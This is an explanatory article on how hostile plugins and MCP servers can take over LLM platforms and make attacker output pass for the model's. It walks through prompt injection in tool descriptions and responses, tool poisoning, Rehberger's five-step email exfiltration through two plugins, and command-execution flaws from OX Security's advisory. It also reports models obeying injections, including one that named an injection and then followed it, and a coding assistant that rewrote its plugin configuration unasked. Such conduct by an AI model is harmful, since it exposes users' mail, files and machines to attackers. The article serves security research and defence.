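# How a Plugin Can Be Used to Take Over an LLM Platform and Impersonate the Model

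## How LLM platforms run plugins and what taking one over means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. On its own, it cannot look up tomorrow's flights, open a mailbox or save a file. Companies that offer LLMs to the public therefore surround them with software, called an LLM platform, that assembles the model's input, stores the user's logins, calls outside services and displays the answers. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot each combine one or more models with such a platform. A plugin is a third-party extension that the platform can call, such as a travel company's flight search or a link to a file store.

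Plugins bring third-party text and code into the platform. A plugin's developer may be dishonest from the start, or an attacker may break into an honest developer's server and turn the plugin against its users. Even if no plugin is malicious, the platform's own code for installing, calling or displaying plugins may contain a mistake that an outsider can exploit. Any of these can put an attacker between the user and the model, able to read the conversation, access the user's connected accounts and insert text that the user mistakes for the model's.

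### The parts of a platform

Suppose a user has connected an assistant to a travel plugin, a mailbox and a file store. She asks it to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday and save a copy of the itinerary in her travel folder.

The model reads a long sequence of text and continues it, either with an answer or with a structured request to use a plugin. The user's question, the operator's standing instructions and a hotel's description of its rooms are all part of that sequence. Labels mark where each piece came from, but nothing else separates them.

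The orchestration layer is ordinary program code that surrounds the model. It controls what the model sees, which plugin receives a request and what appears on the user's screen. When the model produces a request to search for flights, the orchestration layer carries it out.

To read the user's mail, the platform also needs a credential store. When the user signs in with her mail provider and approves the assistant's access, the provider issues an access token, a string that lets anyone who holds it use an account or service without a password. Platforms commonly obtain tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to her account at another. The platform stores the token there and attaches it to later requests, so the model can generate a request to send a message without seeing the token.

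The user sees only the chat window, but the travel plugin usually runs on a computer that its developer controls.

### One request, from installation to answer

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, described how these parts worked together in the original ChatGPT plugins. Each plugin consisted of two files. The manifest gave its name, its login method and two descriptions of its purpose, one for people and one for the model. The other file, the API specification, listed the web addresses (endpoints) to which the platform could send requests, and the data that each one expected. The travel site Kayak, for example, offered an endpoint for flight searches, with a field for the place of departure. A request then passed through six steps:

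1. The user installs the plugin from the platform's store.
2. The platform places the plugin's description and its list of endpoints in the model's context, which is the text the model has before it when it answers.
3. The user types a request.
4. The model selects a plugin whose description fits the request.
5. The platform sends a request to the plugin's server, with values that the model has filled in. These may include facts the user never typed, such as her country and state.
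6. The plugin's server does its work and returns a response, which the model interprets and the platform displays.

The plugin's text enters the model's context twice in this cycle. The description enters at the second step, before the user has asked for anything, and stays there even if she never mentions travel. The plugin's response enters at the last step. The user then reads the model's version of it, and nothing shows which words came from the developer's server.

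Iqbal and colleagues note that the platform mediated nearly every exchange between user and plugin, with a few exceptions such as logging in on the plugin's own service. It separated plugins from one another much less, since all the plugins a user enabled ran in the context of the same conversation. Developers also hosted their own plugins, so although OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed after approval, it did not control the machines running the code that answered requests.

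### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP

OpenAI introduced plugins in March 2023 and dropped them a year later. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its community forum, users could not install new plugins from March 19, 2024, and could continue existing plugin conversations only until April 9. OpenAI replaced plugins with actions, which have a similar structure and are used inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT configured for one purpose.

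In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A developer can write one MCP server, a program that offers tools or data through the protocol, and connect it to many platforms. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) called the protocol the de facto standard. Anthropic reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that the MCP developer kits were downloaded more than 400 million times a month and that Claude's directory listed over 950 servers.

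OpenAI adopted MCP too. It called its next generation of extensions "apps" when it announced them in *Introducing apps in ChatGPT* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI just launched an app store inside ChatGPT* reported that the company's existing "connectors" became apps as well. OpenAI returned to the word "plugin" on July 9, 2026, when it moved its app directory into a new plugin directory, according to Composio's *What are Connectors in ChatGPT and how do you use them?* OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a help page current in late 2026, defines an app as a connection to one outside service and a plugin as a package that can hold apps, skills (written instructions for the model) and extensions to the interface. OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs, and its *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date.

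Other companies use these terms differently. In Anthropic's documentation, a Claude plugin packages skills, commands and agents together with "connectors", Anthropic's word for links to MCP servers. Google calls the services that Gemini can reach "Connected Apps". Microsoft has plugins for Copilot Cowork, and Microsoft (2026) also lists "federated connectors" that fetch third-party data through MCP.

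An extension's label is therefore a poor guide to its risk. The risk depends on whether the package contains only instructions, a link to a remote server, or a program that runs on the user's own computer, and a single plugin can now contain all three.

MCP calls the AI application the *host*. The Model Context Protocol architecture document makes the host responsible for user consent, security policy and combining context from different plugins, so the host contains the orchestration layer. Each plugin is a *server*, and the host runs a separate *client* to maintain the connection to each server. In the running example, one host runs three clients, for the travel service, the mailbox and the file store.

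A server can be local or remote. The host starts a local server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly. A remote server runs elsewhere and receives web requests, typically from many users' clients. The difference matters greatly for security because a hostile local server is already running on the user's computer, while a hostile remote server starts with only what the host sends it.

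The request cycle has changed little since 2023. The host asks each server for its list of tools, and each entry gives the tool's name, description and input specification. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, the host merges the lists from all servers into one registry for the model. When the model selects a tool, the host routes the call to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. Since the protocol's July 2026 revision, each request is self-contained and doesn't need the opening handshake that earlier versions required.

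Two changes affect an attacker's opportunities. First, a server can notify the host that its tools have changed, and the host then typically fetches the new list, so the model may read a different description from the one the user approved. The NSA found that servers a user already trusts can often change their capabilities without new approval. Second, servers can supply interactive pages of their own design, such as forms or maps, for the platform to show inside the chat, whereas in 2023 a plugin's words normally reached the user through the model. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the host displays such a page in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep untrusted code away from the rest of a system.

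Under MCP's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host has to enforce this, but the protocol cannot force it to. Even a host that enforces it separates only the programs. The same model still receives tool descriptions and results from all three plugins, and it can use any of the three.

### What counts as taking over a platform

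A plugin receives some of the user's information in normal use. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, an app may draw on relevant context from the user's conversations and, if she has the Memory feature on, from facts that ChatGPT has saved about her. It may also see her approximate location. If the travel plugin in the example is hostile, its operator learns about the Lisbon trip without attacking anything. Taking over the platform means reaching beyond this information to the mailbox, the file store, or the answers on the screen.

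Iqbal and colleagues called this goal "hijack LLM platform". They defined it as taking over a model, or a user's session with the platform, which lets the attacker impersonate the platform and control its exchanges with the user. They expected that such an attacker could also steal the conversation history and the list of installed plugins, and launch further attacks.

They described takeover by prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that the model reads so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user. A plugin can put the instructions in its description, in a response, or on a web page that a response points the platform to. They also described a delayed version, in which a model retrained on plugin data acquires hidden behaviour that appears later. They offered these as examples, not a complete list, and all of them work by feeding text to the model.

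Their definition concerns what the attacker ends up able to do, however, and faults in ordinary software can give an attacker the same abilities. Cross-site scripting (XSS) runs an attacker's script inside a web page that the user trusts and is logged in to. If the page is the chat window, the script can read the conversation and rewrite an answer after the model has produced it. Remote code execution lets an attacker run a program of their choice on someone else's machine. On the machine that hosts the orchestration layer, that program could alter messages in both directions. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) makes a server send requests to addresses that the attacker cannot reach directly, including internal services that may hold passwords or tokens.

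The two kinds of attack need different fixes. A model that reliably ignored instructions from plugins would stop prompt injection but not a script in the chat window, because the script attack doesn't involve the model. Flawless platform code would still not prevent prompt injection, because the platform is designed to pass the travel plugin's description to the model.

*LLM Platform Security* covers attacks on a user's accounts and on her computer as separate goals with separate methods, such as a false login page or malware disguised as a plugin. The two are hard to separate on current platforms because the platform stores the tokens for the user's accounts, and parts of it may run on her computer. The broader term *platform takeover* is more useful. It means an attacker controls what passes between user, model and plugins. This control can extend to one conversation, one user's account,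 one machine or a whole service.

*Model impersonation* is narrower than takeover. It means making the user, or software acting for the user, accept an attacker's output as the model's. The two often occur together, but either can happen alone. An attacker can silently copy every message without impersonating the model, and a plugin's page that looks like the assistant's answer may deceive the user without controlling anything else.

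### Four levels of control

Suppose the hostile travel plugin has got its instructions into the model's context and the model follows them. Within that conversation, the attacker can obtain the user's messages, the text of files she has uploaded, and any emails the mailbox plugin has fetched. To do so, the attacker has the model include this material in a request to the travel plugin, for example in the "notes" field of a flight search. The attacker can also change the assistant's answers and the details of its calls to other plugins, such as the recipient of an email. That email is sent from the user's real address, even though the travel plugin never had access to her mailbox. Security engineers call an assistant in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

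An attacker with this kind of control can act only through the assistant, so the platform's limits on the assistant still apply. OpenAI lets users choose when ChatGPT must ask permission, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and warns that the second carries elevated risk. If the platform asks before sending, the attacker needs the user to approve the email. Control will usually end with the conversation, unless some of the plugin's text is saved to memory and returns in a later conversation.

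**One user's account.** An attacker who steals the mailbox token can use it without the assistant. The attacker's own software can present the token to the mail provider, then read old messages, delete new ones and email the user's contacts without triggering any of the platform's permission prompts. The damage depends on what the token allows and how carefully services check it. The NSA describes a GitHub plugin that had access to all of a user's code, private and public, when permission for one project might have been enough. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that some servers accept tokens issued for a different service, which lets an attacker reuse stolen tokens on those servers.

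An attacker gains more from the user's account on the LLM platform than from a stolen mailbox token. The account gives access to past conversations, saved memories, and whatever the connected plugins can do. The attacker can also influence future conversations by changing the assistant's standing instructions or installing another plugin. A mailbox token doesn't give this control, but it can help an attacker gain it, because the assistant will read whatever the attacker leaves in the inbox.

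**The machine running the platform** may be the user's laptop or a server her employer operates. An attacker who can run programs there can read whatever files the compromised program can read, often including stored tokens, and can alter the platform's settings or code. The chat window may then show answers that no model produced. The attacker can also send requests from inside the home or office network to systems that refuse connections from the internet.

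A plugin's developer can reach this level without exploiting a flaw. Anthropic's *Use plugins in Claude* states that a plugin's local MCP servers run with the same permissions as any other program on the user's computer. If the user had installed the travel plugin as a local server, its developer would have had those permissions as soon as it started. Anthropic's documentation also describes "mods", plugin components that run inside its coding tool, Claude Code, and can change what the tool does and shows. A sandbox can limit such access where the platform provides one. Otherwise the user relies on any review the plugin passed before she installed it and on her own judgement of its source. Anthropic reviews the plugins in its directory, but not those that users upload themselves or add from another marketplace.

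**A service shared by many customers.** Some parts of a platform, such as the orchestration layer of a commercial chatbot or a model gateway, handle traffic for thousands of people at once. A model gateway forwards requests to one or more models and returns their answers. Companies use gateways to manage several models through a single connection, so every prompt and reply passes through the gateway, which often also holds the keys with which the company pays for the models. An attacker who controls the gateway can read all that traffic, replace the answers sent to any customer, and send requests at the customers' expense, all without tampering with the models or the users' machines.

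A popular plugin is also a shared service, since one remote MCP server can serve thousands of assistants. If someone breaks into the travel company's server, every connected user is exposed to a hostile plugin at once. The intruder starts with only the data that each platform sends to the plugin and must still take over each conversation separately, although the same injected text may work on many of them. An intruder who breaks into the gateway can skip that step because the conversations already pass through it.

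## Takeover through text that plugins give the model

If the hostile travel plugin runs on its developer's own server, the developer cannot directly open the user's mailbox or start programs on her computer. However, the developer can write text that the platform passes to the model, and the model can use the mailbox. This kind of attack does not require a bug in the platform's code.

### Descriptions and responses

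A plugin's description stays in the context throughout a conversation, so an instruction hidden there can affect exchanges unrelated to the plugin, such as ones about cooking or taxes. An attacker who hides instructions in the plugin's responses must wait until the model calls the plugin.

Only the developer, or someone who has broken into the developer's server, controls a plugin's description, but far more people can write text that ends up in its responses. The travel plugin's responses may include hotel reviews by strangers, and the mailbox plugin returns whatever anyone has sent the user. An attacker can therefore get text to the model through a plugin whose developer is honest.

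In MCP, each tool's entry also contains notes on its input fields, which the model reads as it fills in a request. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes both these notes and the tool's main description as free text that the protocol does not validate. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined the code of eleven agent frameworks, which are libraries that developers use to build orchestration layers. All eleven passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them for instructions, web addresses or encoded content.

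### Why models cannot reliably separate data from instructions

Conventional computers have a similar problem. A program's memory holds both instructions and data, and attackers learned to send data that the machine would run as instructions. Operating systems guard against this with data execution prevention, under which a region of memory can be writable or executable, but not both. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this with the model's context, which has no equivalent barrier. Developers can label a passage as a plugin's response and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but they can't guarantee that it always will.

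A strict barrier would also stop plugins from working. The travel plugin's description is supposed to influence the model, for instance by specifying when to search for flights and how to write the dates. A response may also legitimately include a request for a narrower date range. The model has to follow some of the plugin's instructions and reject others, and which ones it should follow often depends on facts outside the text.

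*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email contains no command to ignore the user. The assistant should take the approval into account if it is real, but the same sentence is an attack if the approval is false. The paper argues informally that no fixed policy can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some honest requests. The argument depends on the assistant being unable to check the claim. A platform that could look up the approval in a trusted record would avoid the problem in this case.

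To test how well existing filters handle such claims, they wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed only in one clause, which in one version claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to act. Two widely used injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. The detectors saw only the email, so they couldn't check the claim against the user's instructions.

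A model that ignored every instruction from a plugin could still be misled by false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that disguise false data as something the assistant trusts, such as the origin of a message or the record of an earlier tool call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that hostile data can corrupt the values an assistant passes to its tools. If the travel plugin returns a false contact address for a hotel, the assistant may email the user's passport details to the attacker while following only her instructions.

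### The 2023 study of ChatGPT plugins

Iqbal and colleagues looked for these weaknesses in plugins already in use. They downloaded the manifests of 268 plugins from OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023, and requested the API specification from each plugin's server. They read the files by hand, noting what each plugin did, which accounts it linked to and what data it collected, and compared the results with their list of possible attacks. When a plugin seemed capable of an attack on the list, they installed it in ChatGPT and tried the relevant function. They revised the list as they learned more. They continued until July 31 and included a few plugins that appeared after the initial download.

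The researchers counted six plugins that could hijack the LLM platform, 27 that could hijack a user's account on another service, and 35 that could harvest user data. These figures describe what the plugins could do, and the researchers note that the behaviour might come from bugs or poor practice. Any plugin developer could have attempted a takeover, not only the developers of those six, because every developer supplied a description and responses.

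The researchers did not attack anyone. They considered submitting a hostile plugin to OpenAI's store but decided against it because it might have harmed real users, so the study does not show whether OpenAI's review would have caught one.

The researchers' example of a session takeover is AMZPRO, a plugin that helped people write product descriptions for Amazon. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but AMZPRO's own description instructed it to always reply in English. On July 27, 2023, the researchers enabled AMZPRO and typed a request in Urdu. ChatGPT replied in English without calling the plugin and kept using only English for the rest of the session.

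The test shows that a plugin's description could change ChatGPT's answers throughout a conversation, even when the user had not used the plugin. It doesn't show that ChatGPT would have obeyed a harmful instruction, such as sending the conversation to a stranger. Models often receive legitimate instructions about language, and their safety training gives them no reason to refuse those. Iqbal and colleagues wrote that an attacker could use the same kind of control to steal the conversation history, but the AMZPRO test didn't cover that. The plugin's developer may only have wanted product listings in English.

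Other developers used the same channel for commercial advantage. Expedia used its plugin's description to instruct ChatGPT to use the plugin for any travel question. When the researchers installed it alongside two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which service they preferred. They classified this as one plugin capturing requests on a topic, which they distinguished from hijacking the platform.

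OpenAI had a rule against putting instructions for ChatGPT in plugin responses. A plugin called AI Agents openly broke it by returning a field named "instructions" that explained how ChatGPT should interpret the rest of the response. The instructions were harmless, but the plugin was in the store despite breaking the rule.

Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing them. OpenAI thanked them but judged that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk, and that OpenAI should take them seriously. At OpenAI's suggestion, they also reported problems with the model itself, such as ignoring instructions, through a separate channel. At least one plugin vendor told the researchers that it had reported its own problem to OpenAI because only OpenAI could fix it, and that OpenAI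 had not fixed it.

OpenAI's position is easier to defend for AMZPRO's language rule than for the mechanism behind it, because a security researcher had used injected text to make ChatGPT do something harmful before the study began.

### How one plugin's content can trigger another

In May 2023 Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that used two honest plugins. WebPilot fetched web pages for ChatGPT, and Zapier gave it access to the user's email and other accounts. Rehberger describes the steps in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*:

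1. The attacker places instructions for the model on a web page.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to open the page, and WebPilot returns its text.
3. ChatGPT follows the instructions and uses Zapier to read the user's latest email.
4. ChatGPT summarises the email and adds the summary to a web address that the attacker controls.
5. ChatGPT asks WebPilot to open the address, which delivers the summary to the attacker.

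In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this the first working demonstration he had seen of prompt injection stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins. Unlike AMZPRO, the demonstration showed ChatGPT following a stranger's instructions to read private mail and send part of it away, using access the user had granted for other purposes.

Rehberger named the technique cross-plugin request forgery, after a web attack in which one site makes the user's browser send requests to another. An earlier post, *ChatGPT Plugins*, showed a milder case, where text on a web page made ChatGPT search for flights through Expedia's plugin. The consequences depended on which plugin the text triggered. In Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, a web page used a plugin called Chat With Code to make a user's private GitHub repositories public. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT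 Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reported that hidden instructions in PDFs could also trigger other plugins.

Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. Rehberger explained that a link in the chat would not have been enough, because injected text could make ChatGPT open the link itself. In Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, Rehberger noted that many other plugins in the store still acted without asking the user, and urged OpenAI to fix the problem for all plugins at the platform level.

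### Tool poisoning in MCP

MCP brought renewed attention to malicious descriptions. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs coined the term *tool poisoning* for attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description, and demonstrated them in Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor.

The poisoned tool often attacks only through its description, which contains a false rule that the model applies to the other tools. For example, the travel plugin's description might claim that all outgoing email must pass through a certain relay address, which belongs to the attacker. When the user asks the assistant to write to a colleague, the model enters that address as the recipient. The legitimate mailbox plugin then sends the message, and the log shows a normal call to a trusted plugin.

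In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often this attack works. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned tool. They gave the model the poisoned description along with the real ones and recorded the tool calls it generated. Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average, and in 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of explicit refusals, at fewer than 3% of cases.

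The benchmark counted an attack as successful if the model generated a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the attacker's request, without checking what happened afterwards. It counted an attack as failed if the model called the poisoned tool itself, although a real attacker might still gain from that. In a separate test, attack texts written for tool responses almost never worked when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the texts not specifying when the model should act. How well a model resists attacks through one channel is therefore weak evidence of how well it resists them through the other.

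In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the calls in a sandbox and inspected the resulting files and logs. They tested eight models on 32 cases, five times each. The average attack success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The models also completed the user's request in more than 90% of runs, so the user would often have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

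The researchers found that poisoning a tool the assistant already had succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for adding a new one. They suggest that models check familiar tools less carefully. The two sets of attacks also used differently worded disguises, which could explain the gap. If the result holds, an attacker would have more success breaking into an established plugin than publishing a new one.

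### Results for longer tasks

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as assistants on 245 tasks that took up to 20 steps and used real MCP servers. The tasks covered finance, navigation, code repositories, web browsing and web search, and each contained one of 20 types of attack. Automatic checks recorded whether the assistant completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved the intended result. Attack success rates ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3-235B to 48.2% for o4-mini.

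These overall figures combine different threats. Attacks from the plugin's side succeeded 33.5% of the time. Attacks on the host succeeded 81.9% of the time, but they assumed the attacker could already alter the host's messages, which is itself a form of platform takeover. Some attacks aimed only to make the task fail.

Tool descriptions that redirected the model to a different tool succeeded in 70.6% of cases, while the other forms of tool poisoning averaged 19.1%. Instructions hidden in a tool's response succeeded between 28.6% and 57.1% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a safety warning to the user's request reduced the overall attack success rate from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

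### Results for newer models

Shaikh and Montaruli included more recent models in their tests on July 22–24, 2026. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 software configurations (the eleven frameworks and a direct connection to OpenAI's interface). In each run, the assistant had access to an honest server, a hostile server and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate server recorded any request sent to the attacker's address.

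The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs. In 12.1% of those successes, the planted secret verifiably reached the recording server. A real attacker would receive more than this figure suggests, because about half the successes were calls to tools on the hostile server. The experiment only logged those calls, but a real hostile server would have kept any data they contained.

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of framework. Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which happened to block some of the attacks. Among the models, the rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The table compares selected models across three benchmarks. A dash means the benchmark did not include that model.

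| Model | Liu and colleagues | Zong and colleagues | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 42.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 46.9% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.7% | 31.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | – | 3.6% |
| GPT-5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 0.4% |
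| Amazon Nova Pro | – | – | 49.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears almost defenceless in one test and highly resistant in another, so rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed the tasks without an attack, so a model that rarely manages to call tools could look safe. Failure to call tools doesn't explain the result for Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description.

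A model can recognise an attack and still follow the injected instruction. The attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in only ten runs, but in four of those the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then did what it said.

The newer results also weaken a claim from the earlier benchmarks. Wang et al. and Liu et al. both concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully. In the 2026 test, however, Anthropic's newest models were far more resistant than its older ones. Mistral's newer model was more vulnerable, as attacks succeeded 43.7% of the time against Mistral Large 3, up from 21.6% against Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think each company's investment in alignment is the most likely explanation.

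A model that resists a fixed set of attacks may still be vulnerable to a determined attacker. Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques and used the same texts for every model, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against an email assistant. When they repeatedly revised the attacks to suit the assistant's situation, the success rate rose to 96.7%. Those attacks arrived by email, and there is no comparable result for Claude Fable 5 with tool descriptions revised in this way.

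Some weaknesses may also remain as models improve. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older and newer models on attacks against WebMCP, a related system that lets web pages offer tools to an assistant. Two attacks on how pages register tools still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time on average against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks that relied on persuasive descriptions succeeded less often, and in one case the average success rate fell from 35% on the older models to 17% on the newer ones.

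### Disagreement over who should fix it

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five disclosures of the problem to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain, which makes the most downloaded of the frameworks, replied that its library is supposed to pass on a server's information exactly as received. The maintainers of the MCP developer kit said the host was responsible. Microsoft answered that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that its AutoGen documentation describes such servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes Haystack, took a similar view but agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

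Users choose which plugins to connect, so Microsoft's argument has some force. But a user who trusts a travel company to find flights has not agreed to let it redirect her email. Like OpenAI in 2023, each organisation that replied treated the model's response to plugin text as outside its own responsibility.

### The limits of control through text

An attacker who relies on text cannot be certain that the model will obey, but the outcome is more predictable than the success rates might suggest. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their entire experiment, 93.5% of the combinations of model, framework and attack gave the same result. If each outcome had been an independent draw at the overall success rate, about 65% would have matched. An attacker with access to the same platform could therefore test texts in advance and use one that worked reliably, at least until the company updated the model.

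The platform's limits on the assistant, including any confirmation steps, also apply to the attacker. Stronger separation between plugins would further restrict what the attacker can do. In Rehberger's demonstration, the damage came from Zapier's access to the user's email, and Zapier's confirmation step blocked that attack even though ChatGPT remained vulnerable to injected text.

These limits weaken when the model can run commands or edit the files that control the platform. For example, an injected instruction to change a plugin's settings may cause the platform to start a program the attacker chose. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* reports vulnerabilities in the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI that let attackers run code remotely by supplying false data. Once the attacker's program is running, it no longer depends on the model following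 injected instructions.

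## Flaws in the code that installs and starts plugins

The settings for a local plugin include a command that the platform runs to start it, so anyone who can change those settings can make the platform run a program of their choice. An attacker may change them by misleading the model with an injected instruction, but researchers have also found settings pages open to anyone on the internet. Other flaws let a remote plugin run code on the user's computer during connection or sign-in, before the model has read anything from the plugin.

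### How a platform starts a local plugin

A platform keeps an entry for each plugin in its configuration, which on a laptop is often a text file. For a local MCP server, the entry contains the name of a program and its arguments, the extra words that control what the program does. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) includes a typical entry for Claude Desktop, which consists of a common launcher for JavaScript packages, the name of the package to run and the web address of the plugin.

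If the travel company in the running example offered a local plugin, the user would add an entry of this kind. The platform would then start the plugin in three steps:

1. The platform reads the entry, usually when it starts up or when the user saves a change.
2. It asks the operating system to run the program that the entry names. The new program has the platform's own permissions.
3. The platform sends messages to the program's standard input and reads replies from its standard output, the two text channels that operating systems give every program. MCP calls this method of connection STDIO.

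The platform checks whether the program is an MCP server only at the third step, when the program is already running. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, by the security company OX Security, traces this behavior through MCP's official developer kits. The kit returns a working connection if the program answers as an MCP server should and an error if it doesn't, but the command has run in either case. Someone could replace the travel plugin's command with one that deletes the user's files, and the user might see only a message that the plugin had failed to connect.

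Anyone who can edit the entry can therefore run programs with the platform's privileges. This is harmless on a laptop where only the owner edits the file, because the owner can already run programs, but it is a flaw when the platform lets someone else write the entry.

### What OX Security found in April 2026

OX Security looked for software that allowed this and made more than 30 disclosures to the projects and companies responsible. Many of the flaws received identifiers in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of security flaws. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes each product.

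The simplest cases involved web applications with a settings page for adding MCP servers. The page had a field for the command that starts the server, and the application ran whatever a visitor entered. Some applications required no login. Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications, required an account but let anyone register. GPT Researcher runs on the user's own computer, but a hostile web page open in the user's browser could submit a command to it.

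Other products had tried to block this attack. Letta, a platform for AI agents with long-term memory, offered only remote connections on its settings page. Its server still accepted local ones, so the researchers altered the browser's request in transit and ran a command on Letta's live service. DocsGPT had the same weakness. Flowise and Upsonic allowed only a short list of programs in the command, but some of those programs accept an argument that makes them run any other command.

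In the coding assistant Windsurf, the model could edit the plugin configuration. In OX's demonstration, a user visited the attacker's website and copied a prompt that looked legitimate. The site served different text to Windsurf, with hidden instructions to add a plugin. Windsurf changed its configuration and ran the new command without asking. OX called this a "zero-click" attack. That is a loose use of the term, since the user had to copy a prompt, but she never approved the configuration change. Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all asked for at least one approval first. OX objected that users might approve an edit without knowing what it contained.

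The table lists the products that OX named, with their status as OX gave it except where noted.

| Product | Identifier | Who could choose the command | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Anyone who could reach the settings page | Reported, no fix listed |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Anyone who could reach the settings page | Reported, no fix listed |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Anyone who could reach the settings page | Reported, no fix listed |
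| Langflow | None assigned | Anyone who could reach the server | Acknowledged in March 2026 |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Anyone who could send it network requests | Reported, no fix listed |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | A web page that the user opened | Reported, no fix listed |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Any registered user | Patched |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | A logged-in user | Patched |
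| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | A logged-in user | Affects versions up to 4.10.0 |
| Letta | None assigned | A logged-in user who altered a request | Patched on its own service |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Anyone who sent an altered request | Patched |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | A user who could add plugins | Patched, according to Patch Day Alert |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | A user who could define tasks | Warning added |
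| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | The author of a web page that the assistant read | Reported, no fix listed |

OX also submitted a harmless sample plugin with a hidden command to 11 plugin directories to test whether they would publish it, and nine did. According to TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, GitHub's directory rejected it and Cline's did not respond. An attacker who used this route would not need to alter anyone's configuration, because users would add the plugin's entry themselves.

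### The six live platforms and the 200,000 instances

The researchers ran commands on six live services with real users. The advisory lists only Letta and DocsGPT as having affected production servers, and both had fixed them by the time it appeared. OX withheld the names of three other affected products. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, written soon after the disclosure, found no confirmed attacks that used the flaws.

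Running a command on a company's server does not always give control of its platform. Some vendors rejected OX's reports because their services run such commands inside a sandbox that holds no other customer's data. OX accepted that such a sandbox protects other users, but objected that an attacker could still use the server to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the origin of other traffic. These uses would steal computing power without affecting conversations on the platform.

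OX's headline figures were 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances". Neither its main account nor its advisory shows how it arrived at the last figure. Penligent's *MCP STDIO RCE, The Agent Execution Boundary Failed* points out that the 200,000 refers to installations of all kinds and that only the 7,000 figure counts publicly exposed servers. News reports confused the two. TechTalks, for example, wrote of more than 200,000 "public servers".

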